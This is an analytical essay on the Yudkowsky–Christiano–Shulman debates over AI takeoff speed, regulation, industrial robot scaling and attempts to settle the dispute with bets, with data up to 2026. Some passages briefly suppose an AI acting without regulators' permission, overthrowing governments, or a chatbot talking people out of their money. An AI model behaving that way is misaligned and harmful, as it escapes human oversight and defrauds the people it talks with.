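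The next stage of AI development should provide a better test of the two views. If Christiano's model is right, AI companies' pace of progress should double and stay doubled while people still do about half of the work. Yudkowsky's model would look more plausible if AI's share of research kept rising past half with little change in the overall pace, and the pace then jumped when a model no longer needed people.

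## Whether regulation would keep early AI out of the economy

Even if AI greatly speeds up research inside AI companies, the rest of the economy may make little use of it. Yudkowsky thought that a lack of permission limited growth more than a lack of cleverness, so he expected most industries to turn down what early AI could offer. AI could then become dangerous without first making the world much richer.

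Astral Codex Ten calls this a contingent disagreement, because Yudkowsky also expected AI itself to advance suddenly. He found it very plausible that a world with open borders and looser rules on housing and medicine would double its output before AGI had much effect, though the doubling might take more than four years.

### What more intelligence wouldn't speed up

One of his main examples was vaccines. He said in Yudkowsky and Christiano that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was "bureaucratic time". An AI that designed one in an hour would therefore save less than a day.

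Moderna's Covid vaccine partly supports Yudkowsky. The company settled the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. But the regulators took only 18 days to decide once Moderna applied. Making doses, testing them, and waiting for enough volunteers to catch the disease took most of the remaining time. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have shortened the wait, but no country allowed one until 2021. Still, a good part of the delay came from testing whether the vaccine worked, which people would have wanted to know even without regulation.

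With housing, the obstacle is more clearly a lack of permission. Yudkowsky argued that governments could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and letting people build. They forbid both, so he expected them to forbid AIs to build houses too. Flawless machine translation would face similar limits, since language is only one barrier to trade and to hiring people abroad.

Yudkowsky called a self-driving car that manages 99% of road situations almost worthless. Such a car would go wrong on about 18% of journeys that involve 20 of these situations. He suggested in Christiano and colleagues that these cars would still work in a new city where fences kept everything else off the roads, but that nobody could get permission to build such a city. According to Astral Codex Ten, he seriously thought that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving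 car.

### Bitcoin and e-gold

Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep slightly clever innovations out of the economy, and only those clever enough to get past the authorities would succeed. His example was digital money. E-gold, launched in 1996, let people pay each other online with claims on stored gold. American prosecutors charged its operators with money laundering and with transmitting money without a licence, and they pleaded guilty in 2008. An e-gold that worked 10% better would have been just as illegal. Bitcoin had no central operator to prosecute, and its total value grew to a trillion dollars.

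Yudkowsky thought costs in aircraft, medical technology and housing came mainly from regulation, so modest improvements would make little difference. He asked where a general AI revolution could happen, "short of the AI being literally revolutionary enough to overthrow governments". On this view, AI's economic effects could stay small while AI improved steadily, then grow suddenly when an AI no longer needed anyone's permission.

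The comparison shows that an innovation can get around the law by changing who is responsible for it, but not that most profitable uses of AI need to do this. E-gold was in a business that governments watch closely because criminals use it, whereas a manufacturer usually needs no licence to try using AI to waste less steel.

### What would grow first

Christiano didn't understand why Yudkowsky kept talking about houses and healthcare. He thought neither mattered much at the start of explosive growth, whether takeoff was hard or soft, because they expand slowly and have limited effects on other industries. He was thinking of semiconductors, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and the many things that go into a data centre. Companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing hardware and what it takes to make it.

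Cotra pointed out that some useful applications of AI were already allowed. Google was using machine learning to share out work among its AI chips, and programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. She expected much more such use in chip design, manufacturing and shipping logistics, where customers never see the AI and few rules apply to it. Yudkowsky replied that sharing out work among chips has an obvious limit, and he doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much. But Cotra had only claimed that companies were free to use AI in these ways.

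They also disagreed about whether every government would keep early AI out of the economy. Christiano thought some would, but that it was improbable that all would. Yudkowsky answered that every developed country rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes. Still, one permissive country matters more for chips than for houses, because it can export chips or sell computing power over the internet.

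To see how much regulators would have to block, suppose AI can't enter part of the economy, that part stops growing, and the rest has to double total output in four years by itself.

| Share of the economy open to AI | How much the open part must grow | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 32% |
| 20% | 6 times | 57% |
| 10% | 11 times | 82% |
| 2.5% | 41 times | 153% |

So the economy could still double if rules covered half of it, but probably not if they covered nearly all of it. The calculation also leaves out prices. If chips become plentiful and houses don't, chips get cheaper relative to houses, and an elevenfold rise in chip production adds much less to measured output than it would at the old prices.

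Yudkowsky conceded that if AI did much more of the work in whole cycles of chip manufacturing, with no bottlenecks outside AI, this would be "a much more material element of a foom cycle" than he usually imagined. He still thought hardware mattered less than software. He guessed that doubling the supply of hardware might bring AGI about three months closer, while Christiano guessed about a year. Quadrupling it would then save six months on Yudkowsky's estimate and two years on Christiano's.

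### Whether the delay shrinks gradually

In his essay, Christiano had discussed deployment lag, the time between building an AI and putting it to work. He accepted that existing AI was slow to deploy and expected powerful AI to be quick to deploy, but he thought systems in between would take an intermediate time. A more capable AI can use a firm's existing software and follow instructions written for people, so the firm has less to change.

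Yudkowsky attributed most of the lag to regulation, slow adoption and "bureaucratic sclerosis" in companies and governments. Better AI wouldn't necessarily shorten these delays. He expected the lag to end abruptly when an AI acted on its own without asking regulators.

Even a lag that shrinks gradually can produce a sudden effect. Suppose one AI is ready now and takes five years to spread through the economy. A better one is ready in two years and takes another two to spread, and a third is ready in three years and takes six months. The third finishes spreading first, after three and a half years. Christiano's argument therefore also depends on AI generations arriving slowly enough for the earlier ones to affect the economy.

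### Why low earnings couldn't refute Yudkowsky

Near the end of the first debate, Christiano said his main update was about regulation. He now understood that Yudkowsky thought somebody might come out of nowhere with an AI that could end the world, but didn't expect anybody to do so with a highly profitable one. Christiano had been using money as a general measure of an advance's importance, and the two men could no longer use it to compare their views.

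If rules keep weak AI out of most industries, AI will earn little whether it is still weak or close to being able to destroy the world, so people could not judge its abilities from its low earnings. Yudkowsky added that even useful AI might earn little, because competition between suppliers would pass most of the benefit to customers.

This protected Yudkowsky's view only against low earnings. Christiano was willing to treat slow growth in AI as significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because he forecast that it would rise quickly to absurd levels. Rapid growth should then count against Yudkowsky, but he had already named some exceptions. He said that if he had to bet on a large jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, such as Codex or AI companions. He also imagined a chatbot earning trillions by talking hundreds of millions of people out of their money, though he didn't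 expect it. High earnings from programming tools and chatbots therefore count only weakly against his view, while high earnings throughout the economy would count much more.

Comparing the work AI takes over with the money it saves would test whether regulation is blocking AI's economic benefits more directly than looking at AI companies' revenue. Yudkowsky asked whether it would support his view if chip factories became more and more automated but their costs did not fall. Christiano said he would be a bit surprised if costs fell only half as much as the savings on labour implied, and more surprised if they didn't fall at all.

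### Driverless taxis and data centres

Driverless taxis have spread slowly, but regulation, the reason Yudkowsky gave, was not the main cause. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, almost a year before the debates. California regulators approved an unrestricted paid service in San Francisco in August 2023. Two months later they suspended a rival, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. By early 2026 Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, while Uber was arranging more than 600 times as many trips worldwide.

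The cost of the cars, the demand for rides and the work of making the system safe all seem to have limited Waymo's growth at least as much as the law did. If permission had been the main limit, Waymo should have grown fastest in the most permissive states, such as Arizona, which had required very little of driverless-car companies since the 2010s. But in late 2025 Waymo had about 500 cars in Phoenix and about 1,000 in the San Francisco area. Waymo staff also advise its cars remotely when they get stuck, so a car doesn't have to handle every situation alone to be worth running.

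Some places did keep driverless taxis out. New York City gave Waymo its first testing permit only in August 2025, and required a trained person behind the wheel. But Chinese cities had allowed driverless taxis too, and Baidu's service reached 250,000 rides a week that autumn. This is closer to Christiano's expectation that governments would differ than to Yudkowsky's claim that they all make the same mistakes.

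Data centres have met more resistance than Christiano and Cotra suggested. According to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025. They objected to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. National politicians often favoured building more, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

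Developers could also try another county, or build first and argue about permits later. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines for its first Colossus data centre in Memphis without air-pollution permits, claiming that temporary machines didn't need them. The county later approved 15 turbines. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's second Colossus as the largest data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Local objections have evidently slowed construction in some places but haven't stopped the boom.

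The chip industry has grown as Christiano expected. *Nvidia Doubled Its Quarterly Revenue to $96 Billion and Crushes Estimates* (Fortune, 2026) reports that $89 billion of that quarter's sales were for data centres. But this growth doesn't yet meet the condition in Yudkowsky's concession. Electricity, building permits and factories that take years to build still limit how quickly companies can add computing power, however much AI helps design the chips.

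### Many users, little growth

Ordinary people took up AI quickly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Firms have been slower. Figures in *Preparing Workers for an Uncertain AI Future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show that the share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, and employees may use AI without telling their employer.

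Large firms are further ahead, but often can't identify a financial benefit. In *The State of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were extending their use of AI agents across the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown since the year before.

This gap between use and benefit is one of the signs Christiano said would favour Yudkowsky, who had included sluggish companies in his account of the lag. However, a law can hold back every firm in an industry at once. If most of the delay comes instead from firms that haven't reorganised, competition should gradually shorten it, because slow firms can lose customers to faster ones.

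World output was still growing at only a little over 3% in 2025. In the United States, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, about 4% of the economy, accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, later estimated that AI investment contributed close to zero to American growth over the whole year, because most of the equipment was imported, and imports don't count towards domestic output.

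Both men were measuring the cost of building AI's infrastructure, which is a poor measure of how much people gain from using AI. Imports cancel out for the world as a whole, but the effect on output is still modest. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to raise their capital spending from $410 billion in 2025 to about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon Capex Spending to Hit $725 Billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Even if none of the extra $315 billion replaced other investment, it would add roughly a quarter of one percent to world output.

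### How close the world is to trillions

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending, including on new computing clusters, to reach "something more like trillions" before the end of takeoff, and revenue probably to reach trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

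Revenue has moved a good part of the way toward $1 trillion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR Reached Over $20 Billion in 2025, CFO Says* (2026). In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion, in *OpenAI's Annual Recurring Revenue Nears $70B* (2026). Reuters cited one source who put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion at the end of July, in *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion, Source Says* (2026). If both reports are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year, and three more doublings would take them past $1 trillion.

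Data-centre spending is closer. The four companies' capital spending for 2025 and 2026 totals over $1.1 trillion, and another 77% rise would bring spending in 2027 alone above $1 trillion. But some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and much of the AI equipment serves customers rather than research.

Research spending is much further from trillions. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and model training. The four big companies reported about $210 billion in research and development spending that year, but this covers all their products, not just AI, and includes some of Amazon's running costs. Spending on AI research alone must have been well below that, though it has surely grown since.

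Yudkowsky also set a lower threshold, saying that once particular AGI projects cost more than $50 billion, an observer should start to think the world looked a little more like Christiano's. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favour Christiano by 20 to 1. Amazon alone later raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to about $220 billion, so spending has probably passed the $50 billion threshold if a company's whole AI programme counts as a project. No company is known to have spent anything like $50 billion on training a single model.

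Christiano's main conclusion didn't depend on trillions in spending. When Yudkowsky asked why hundreds of billions wouldn't be enough, Christiano agreed that spending on that scale would already make it hard for anyone to pull ahead, though someone still could. That doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry that most of the money might go into the wrong designs.

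## Shulman's case for an industrial route to takeoff

Carl Shulman didn't accept that regulation would stop early AI from adding much to the economy. On the evening of 21 September 2021, he posted a long message in which he went through the American economy industry by industry. He and Yudkowsky argued about it that night, and about trends in AI itself the next morning. In 2023 Shulman said he expected that once AI had automated mental work, robots would build more robots, and their number might double every few months.

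### Chips, spending and scaling laws

Shulman predicted that AI chip use would keep growing at enormous rates, and that buyers would get more value from the chips than they paid. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker, had risen more than fiftyfold since 2014. Investors valued it at more than twice as much as Intel, which made sense only if they expected more extreme growth. He also expected developers to keep spending more on each model, though spending would rise more slowly than when a model cost under $1 million.

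Yudkowsky found this fairly plausible, partly because it was already happening. He thought the chips might go to profitable uses on the fringes of the economy, such as AI girlfriends, without speeding up the rest of it. Shulman called the example silly and said that large companies were already putting AI into their software and internal processes, a market more than ten times bigger.

Shulman based his forecast for language models on scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. These had held while computing power grew by eight or nine powers of ten. He was confident that they would hold for about two more, but not for ten more. Yudkowsky reasoned that since GPT-3 had cost about $12 million, somebody should be willing to spend $120 million on its successor two years later. Shulman added that the computing power needed for a given result had been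 halving every 16 months, which is a factor of 2.8 in two years. Together, the extra spending and the efficiency gains would give the successor about 30 times as much effective computing power as GPT-3.

Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4 matched the predicted test results and yet hardly seemed smarter in conversation. Shulman replied that as models' test results had improved, people had also judged the models to make more sense, and he expected this to continue. Yudkowsky also compared betting on trends to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, since each success earns a little credit and a break in the trend loses much more. Shulman agreed that trends break, and more often further into the future.

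### The industries open to automation

Shulman's survey used official figures for American output by industry. He gave rough sizes for most of the industries and explained why he thought companies could automate them under existing law.

| Industry | Size he gave | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | trillions of dollars | Robotic factories are legal, and firms can build them in friendly places |
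| Farming and food processing | none given | The law permits software that controls the machinery |
| Warehouses and logistics | hundreds of billions | Few rules apply |
| Driving | hundreds of billions | Regulators were keen to allow cars as safe as human drivers |
| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | about a trillion | AI could take orders and track stock |
| Software | nearly half a trillion | Almost no rules cover how firms write it |
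| Finance | over a trillion | AI could help with sales and management |
| Sales and marketing | "big" | Fairly unregulated |
| Medicine and law | none given | A licensed person could pass on the machine's advice |
| Construction | hundreds of billions | AI could make permitted building more efficient |

He relied on recent attempts at automation more than on older history. Tesla had wanted to automate more of its car production, but robots couldn't do enough of the tasks cheaply. Amazon's warehouses already used many robots and needed better software to use more. Regulators had let Tesla sell its Autopilot driving system, while Waymo was still trying to make its cars safer and lower their cost. In all these cases, he thought the technology was holding companies back more than the law was.

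Shulman thought that many very charismatic chatbots would be enough to more than double American output. They could sell things, give advice, and coach manual workers in skilled jobs. He said this would hold even with strong Baumol effects, in which a growing share of spending goes to services that don't get cheaper when some goods do.

If manufacturing is worth about $2.5 trillion, the sizes he gave for the industries in his table add up to roughly $6 trillion, a quarter of the American economy in 2021. Those industries would have to grow fivefold to double the whole economy by themselves, so his estimate probably also depends on the gains from coaching and on the regulated professions.

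Shulman also wasn't predicting in this argument that output will double before AI surpasses humans. He said that AI this capable would be extremely valuable for AI research, so much of its labour would go there. Earlier systems would have weaknesses that stopped them from automating AI research, and the same weaknesses would limit them elsewhere. He expected a lot of economic value to "leak out" beforehand, but gave no figure.

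### Would this reasoning have predicted the pandemic?

Yudkowsky answered by applying Shulman's style of reasoning to Covid vaccines. He thought someone reasoning this way in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would let companies build mRNA vaccine factories long before American regulators gave approval. Individuals and countries such as Israel would have paid high prices for the first doses, and the results would have persuaded other governments. President Trump would have overruled any regulator who got in the way. Pfizer and Moderna did build up their capacity to make mRNA vaccines months before approval, and Israel did pay a high price for early doses. But no country sold or used these vaccines long before American regulators authorised them, although Russia and China started giving people their own vaccines before the final trials were complete.

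Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals were among the most regulated tenth of industries, and even there start-ups were free to use AI to design drugs. Yudkowsky's story also required regulators to become far better than usual, whereas Shulman's estimates assumed that they would go on as before. Shulman admitted to losing an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic, but he had won another that vaccine approval and deployment would be faster than ever before. A reader later pointed out that manufacturers had received the 1957 flu virus in May and had a vaccine in use by October. So the record holds only if one excludes flu vaccines, which makers can adapt from earlier ones.

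The vaccine example tests whether governments will relax their rules when there is a good reason to, but most of Shulman's industries didn't need them to. Another reader suggested a better objection, that governments might impose new rules once computers were about to transform an industry, which Shulman's survey of existing law can't rule out.

Yudkowsky complained more generally that Shulman had listed cheerful ingredients without saying "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". Shulman answered that past growth already included a normal rate of stupid mistakes, so extending the trend allowed for them. He added that AI would be so powerful that its effect would still be very large after a typical reduction. This is a good answer for chip sales, which have a long record, but a weaker one for AI that can run whole businesses, because no past trend shows how badly people would use it.

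Yudkowsky and Shulman came closest to agreement on translation. Yudkowsky thought it could plausibly produce a sudden economic gain, and Shulman estimated that seamless translation would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, partly by making outsourcing easier. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been shocked if people used it widely, but he would have been impressed if it had raised world output. They also agreed that it would support Yudkowsky's view if a single discovery, far more important than the transformer, led to sudden large improvements in automated programming or mathematics.

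### Software first, then factories

Yudkowsky asked Shulman what he would think if AI became powerful without a sharp rise in world output three years earlier. Shulman replied that Yudkowsky might be confusing Shulman's views with Christiano's. He thought that AI at roughly human level in all fields would lead to an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year.

In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman said that companies will use AI wherever it earns the most. At first they will use it to improve AI software, because a better program can run immediately on every chip they own, while a better chip design takes months to produce and doesn't improve existing chips. Software therefore "runs ahead" until improvements become hard to find, and then companies increasingly apply AI to the physical world.

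Christiano and Shulman both expected continuous progress, but Christiano expected fast industrial growth and a four-year doubling of world output before AI could run research experiments without people. In Shulman's order of events, AI research can accelerate before factories change much. This is closer than Christiano's view to Yudkowsky's expectation that the economy would stay ordinary until late in the process.

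In Shulman's account, AI begins its physical expansion with machines it can already control, such as cars and industrial robots. There are too few of these, and good robotic hands are especially scarce, so it also employs people. An untrained worker wears a headset and a smartphone, and an AI watches and tells them what to do. Shulman estimated that hand movements make up perhaps a tenth of the work people do, even in factories, where staff spend much of their time inspecting things and making decisions. Office workers whose mental work had lost its value could move to physical jobs.

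These workers then convert car factories to make robots, as American manufacturers switched to weapons during the Second World War. The robot industry was making hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while carmakers were making over 60 million cars. Shulman reckoned that the same weight of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year. At 1.5 tonnes a car, that allows 90 kilograms for each robot, which is enough for a human-sized machine, though robots need more expensive parts per kilogram. Robots can work around the clock, so after a few years of production at that rate they would be doing more physical work than people, and could build the next factories themselves.

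### How long a doubling takes

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and works day and night, replacing four people who each earn $50,000 a year. Suppose it produces $200,000 a year after the cost of materials and repairs, and its owners reinvest all of that in new robots and equipment. The growth rate is then $200,000 divided by the value of the robot and everything it works with, including its share of factories, mines and power stations.

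| Price of the robot | Other equipment per robot | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | none | 2 months |
| $50,000 | $125,000 | 7 months |
| $50,000 | $250,000 | 12 months |
| $25,000 | $250,000 | 11 months |
| $50,000 | $550,000 | 25 months |

The price of the other equipment affects the doubling time much more than the price of the robot. When a robot needs $250,000 of equipment, halving the robot's price shortens the doubling time by only about a month. If everything takes six months to start working after it is paid for, the two-month doubling time becomes five months and the twelve-month doubling time becomes sixteen.

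Shulman treated the cost of factories differently, because companies usually spread it over about ten years of production, while an industry that doubles in one year has to recover most of it in that year. This makes the capital cost about ten times higher. He expected mass production, better designs and the removal of human mental labour to cut costs enough to offset this, which would give a doubling time of under a year at first, and later of a few months. The size of those savings is the least certain part of his calculation.

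Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, made two rough estimates of their own. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They reduced this to a year or less because AI would manage the factories better. Their second estimate considered a $100,000 robot that does six times the work of a labourer earning $40,000. The robot would pay back its cost in five months. After allowing for new factories and cheaper mental labour, they again arrived at about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The first estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on, and Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note.

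Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), included the missing suppliers in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026). He used government tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, and figures for the equipment each industry needs. He assumed that computers and $30,000 robots replaced all human labour but that production methods stayed the same. After allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, he estimated that the economy could double in 1.2 years if factories ran at the rates they could sustain in an emergency, or in nine months if they never stopped. If a plausible share of output went to consumption, doubling would take 2.2 and 1.2 years respectively.

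Those rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how quickly the American economy could get there without lowering anyone's standard of living. Binder treats energy output as the best measure of the economy's size. With half of all output saved and a six-month construction delay, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. His central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* is a doubling time of four to eight months, before accounting for consumption, if firms also choose faster production methods, such as putting up cheap buildings that don't last long.

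If world output followed Binder's path for energy, takeoff would be slow or close to it by Christiano's test, because the first doubling would take about four years and later ones would be faster. However, output could rise before energy does. Davidson and Hadshar guess that human workers directed by AI could produce about ten times as much in total. If even a fifth of that gain came within one year, output would double in that year, and takeoff would probably be fast. Whether takeoff is slow or fast therefore depends on how quickly people reorganise their work around AI's instructions, which can't be predicted from either calculation.

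### Limits and objections

Energy is eventually the main limit on physical growth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Shulman said that humanity uses less than a thousandth of what the Earth could handle, which leaves room for at least ten doublings, or about a decade of growth at one doubling a year. Living things show that much faster reproduction is physically possible, though nobody knows how to build a factory that grows the way bacteria do. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes with plenty of food, and the fastest cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day.

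Oil would run short much sooner. Binder found that, with today's methods, making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. At present costs, switching to nuclear power or to solar power with storage would slow growth. Copper ore would also get poorer, though aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

Readers of Part 1 questioned whether chip production could expand quickly enough, since the process is complicated and the equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so firms could make up for the delay by starting to expand production earlier. He admitted that he hadn't studied the problem in detail. His reply also depends on AI needing no more computing power than his estimate allows.

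Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. One answer was that most of the output would be more factories, which governments might want for an arms race. Growth would then depend on what the owners of AI wanted to build, as well as on what robots could make. Binder's account of the transition has a similar weakness, because he assumes a planner who always invests in the right industries. Real investors would make mistakes, which would slow the transition, although better technology, which he mostly leaves out, would speed it up.

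He accepts that standard economic forecasts of slow growth may be right if AI never automates all human labour. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in industry than in software. Factories already make machines for other factories, while nobody knows whether software improvements would come easily enough to keep accelerating.

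### Robots in 2026

Robots are still far from doing all physical work. Manufacturers installed between about 520,000 and 555,000 industrial robots a year from 2021 to 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so the main market for robots barely grew. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, which supports Shulman's view that companies would be free to automate their warehouses. But in 2024 Amazon removed its checkout-free system, another of his examples, from its larger American grocery stores, though no regulator had told it to.

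Production of humanoid robots is growing from a tiny base. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) put it at perhaps 10,000 a year, at a cost of about $100,000 each. If the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, as it did for solar panels, making a thousand times as many would lower it to around $10,000.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years, averaged over all types. Supplies of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a joint move slowly and accurately, limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Epoch puts that at 30 times current output, which implies about 17,000 a year now. Epoch expects the limit to rise as suppliers expand, but production can't grow much faster than the present trend until suppliers build new factories.

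Binder cites an Epoch estimate that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared. Going from 17,000 to 5 million takes just over eight doublings. At one doubling every three years, that would take about 25 years. Doing it in five years would require a doubling every seven months.

Demand on that scale would require much better robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that even the most successful companies have deployed only a handful of humanoids, in carefully controlled trials. It estimates that suppliers could support tens or hundreds of thousands in the near term, but says that no capable, efficient and safe humanoid exists yet. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists cost, dexterity, reliability and safety around people as the remaining problems.

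Shulman expected AI to solve the problems of controlling robots after it had automated most mental work, so the shortage of useful robots in 2026 doesn't contradict him. He said in 2023 that robotics was lagging behind programming because an AI can test a program immediately and without risk, while a robot has to practise in the physical world or in a sufficiently realistic simulation.

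## Why they could not find predictions to disagree on

Christiano wanted to settle some of the dispute with bets. Within minutes of joining the first debate, he offered to put some bets about 2025 on the record so that people could later see who had been right. On 21 September 2021, he, Yudkowsky and Cotra spent nearly two hours looking for something to bet on but found nothing.

### What Christiano offered

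Christiano was willing to bet on the economic value of language and coding models in two, five or ten years, their scores on standard tests, progress in robotics, wages, the sizes of industries or the price of computing power. He would even bet on what some third person would think of AI progress in five years. Yudkowsky could pick the topic, and Christiano would state a number for him to bet against. Cotra suggested other questions, such as whether coding models would double programmers' productivity and whether the best researchers would earn $20 million a year.

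Yudkowsky turned down nearly all of this. "I don't think I know numbers," he said. To predict the next few years, he would extend the same trends as Christiano, or ask a superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments), who would do much the same. He thought Christiano was better placed to know where Christiano's way of thinking gave unusual answers.

In the first debate, Christiano had already made one unusual prediction, that Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI because it couldn't keep charging so much more for its chips than they cost to make. Yudkowsky said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, but he had no opposing forecast, so he couldn't claim a win when the prediction failed badly.

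### The candidate bets

Christiano expected the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to start below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he'd have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast. But stagnation wouldn't have surprised Christiano either, so he wanted the bet to cover only big jumps in value.

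Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano could win if income grew smoothly and Yudkowsky could win if it was jumpier, but he didn't know how to measure jumpiness. Christiano pointed out that this might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers would take time to adopt even a suddenly better model. Competition between sellers could also hide a jump in value. Two months later, in comments on the published log, Christiano suggested a measure for machine translation. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year, and that most of its growth would come in years when its value less than tripled. Yudkowsky thought adoption could jump but doubted that anyone could charge much, so he asked about the number of users instead. They didn't agree on a bet about that either.

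Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, and wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. This was the nearest they came to a bet that night, but Yudkowsky couldn't have won it before the catastrophe. As Christiano said, "you don't get to win until doom". Such a year was also compatible with Yudkowsky's view. If it happened, he would only have said that events sounded more like Christiano's story.

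A deadline would have helped. Suppose Christiano had given a 30% chance to such a year before 2030, and Yudkowsky 5%. If it happened, the odds between their views would shift sixfold towards Christiano. If it didn't, they would shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. That shift is small, but it could come while Yudkowsky was still alive. However, a prediction with a deadline also depends on when powerful AI will arrive, and someone can expect a slow takeoff that starts in 2050.

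The MATH benchmark is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Cotra expected Christiano to forecast scores from how they rose with model size and an estimate of when companies would train bigger models. She was surprised that Yudkowsky wouldn't bet on scores rising faster than such a forecast, since he thought trends broke upward more often than she or Christiano did. He answered that he wouldn't necessarily predict a break on a benchmark that already had a two-year trend. Before betting, he also wanted to know that Christiano's default forecast differed from his own. Cotra asked whether he would bet on six benchmarks, or against Christiano's method rather than Christiano's judgment, but neither suggestion led to a bet.

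Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that the time between an AI first managing a task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano welcomed this and suggested measuring how long AI took to go from doing the work of an engineer paid $50,000 a year to doing that of one paid $500,000. But he also expected such progress to take years, rather than the decades that chess and Go had taken. Yudkowsky feared that somebody would collect the data and find a shortening trend, and that he and Christiano would then both say they had expected it.

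Yudkowsky thought models like GPT-3 would need a major new architecture before they seemed to grasp what was going on. Christiano thought adding layers, and perhaps changing what the model was trained to do, would be enough. He listed some possible changes and asked Yudkowsky which were large. Yudkowsky's answers implied that researchers were already making more than one large change a year, so a large change in GPT-5 would hardly distinguish their views. Yudkowsky replied that large changes are easy to try, but few bring large improvements. He also worried that some odd trick would work much better than he could have foreseen. By then he was running out of energy, and the session ended soon afterwards.

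Christiano's view implied that some things couldn't happen until the world economy had doubled over a four-year period. Yudkowsky asked him for the least impressive of these, because it would give the earliest date at which the two disagreed. Christiano suggested prototype factories that build other factories in under two years. Yudkowsky expected such factories only after the end of the world. He would accept that he had been wrong if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including the mines and chips. But he complained that this test could only prove Christiano right.

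They had the same trouble with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell an AI from a human by talking to both. Christiano didn't expect an AI to fool competent judges before the four-year doubling, and Yudkowsky didn't expect it before the end of the world, so both would have bet against it. As Christiano said, his view ruled out only feats that would themselves have made the economy double in four years, so his list of ruled-out feats could include only ones that come late in AI's development.

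### Why the search kept failing

Yudkowsky's distinctive predictions were mostly about the last months before catastrophe, when nobody could collect on a bet. Bettors can get around this by paying in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, because its terms amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. Christiano also wanted evidence before the end, which such a bet can't provide.

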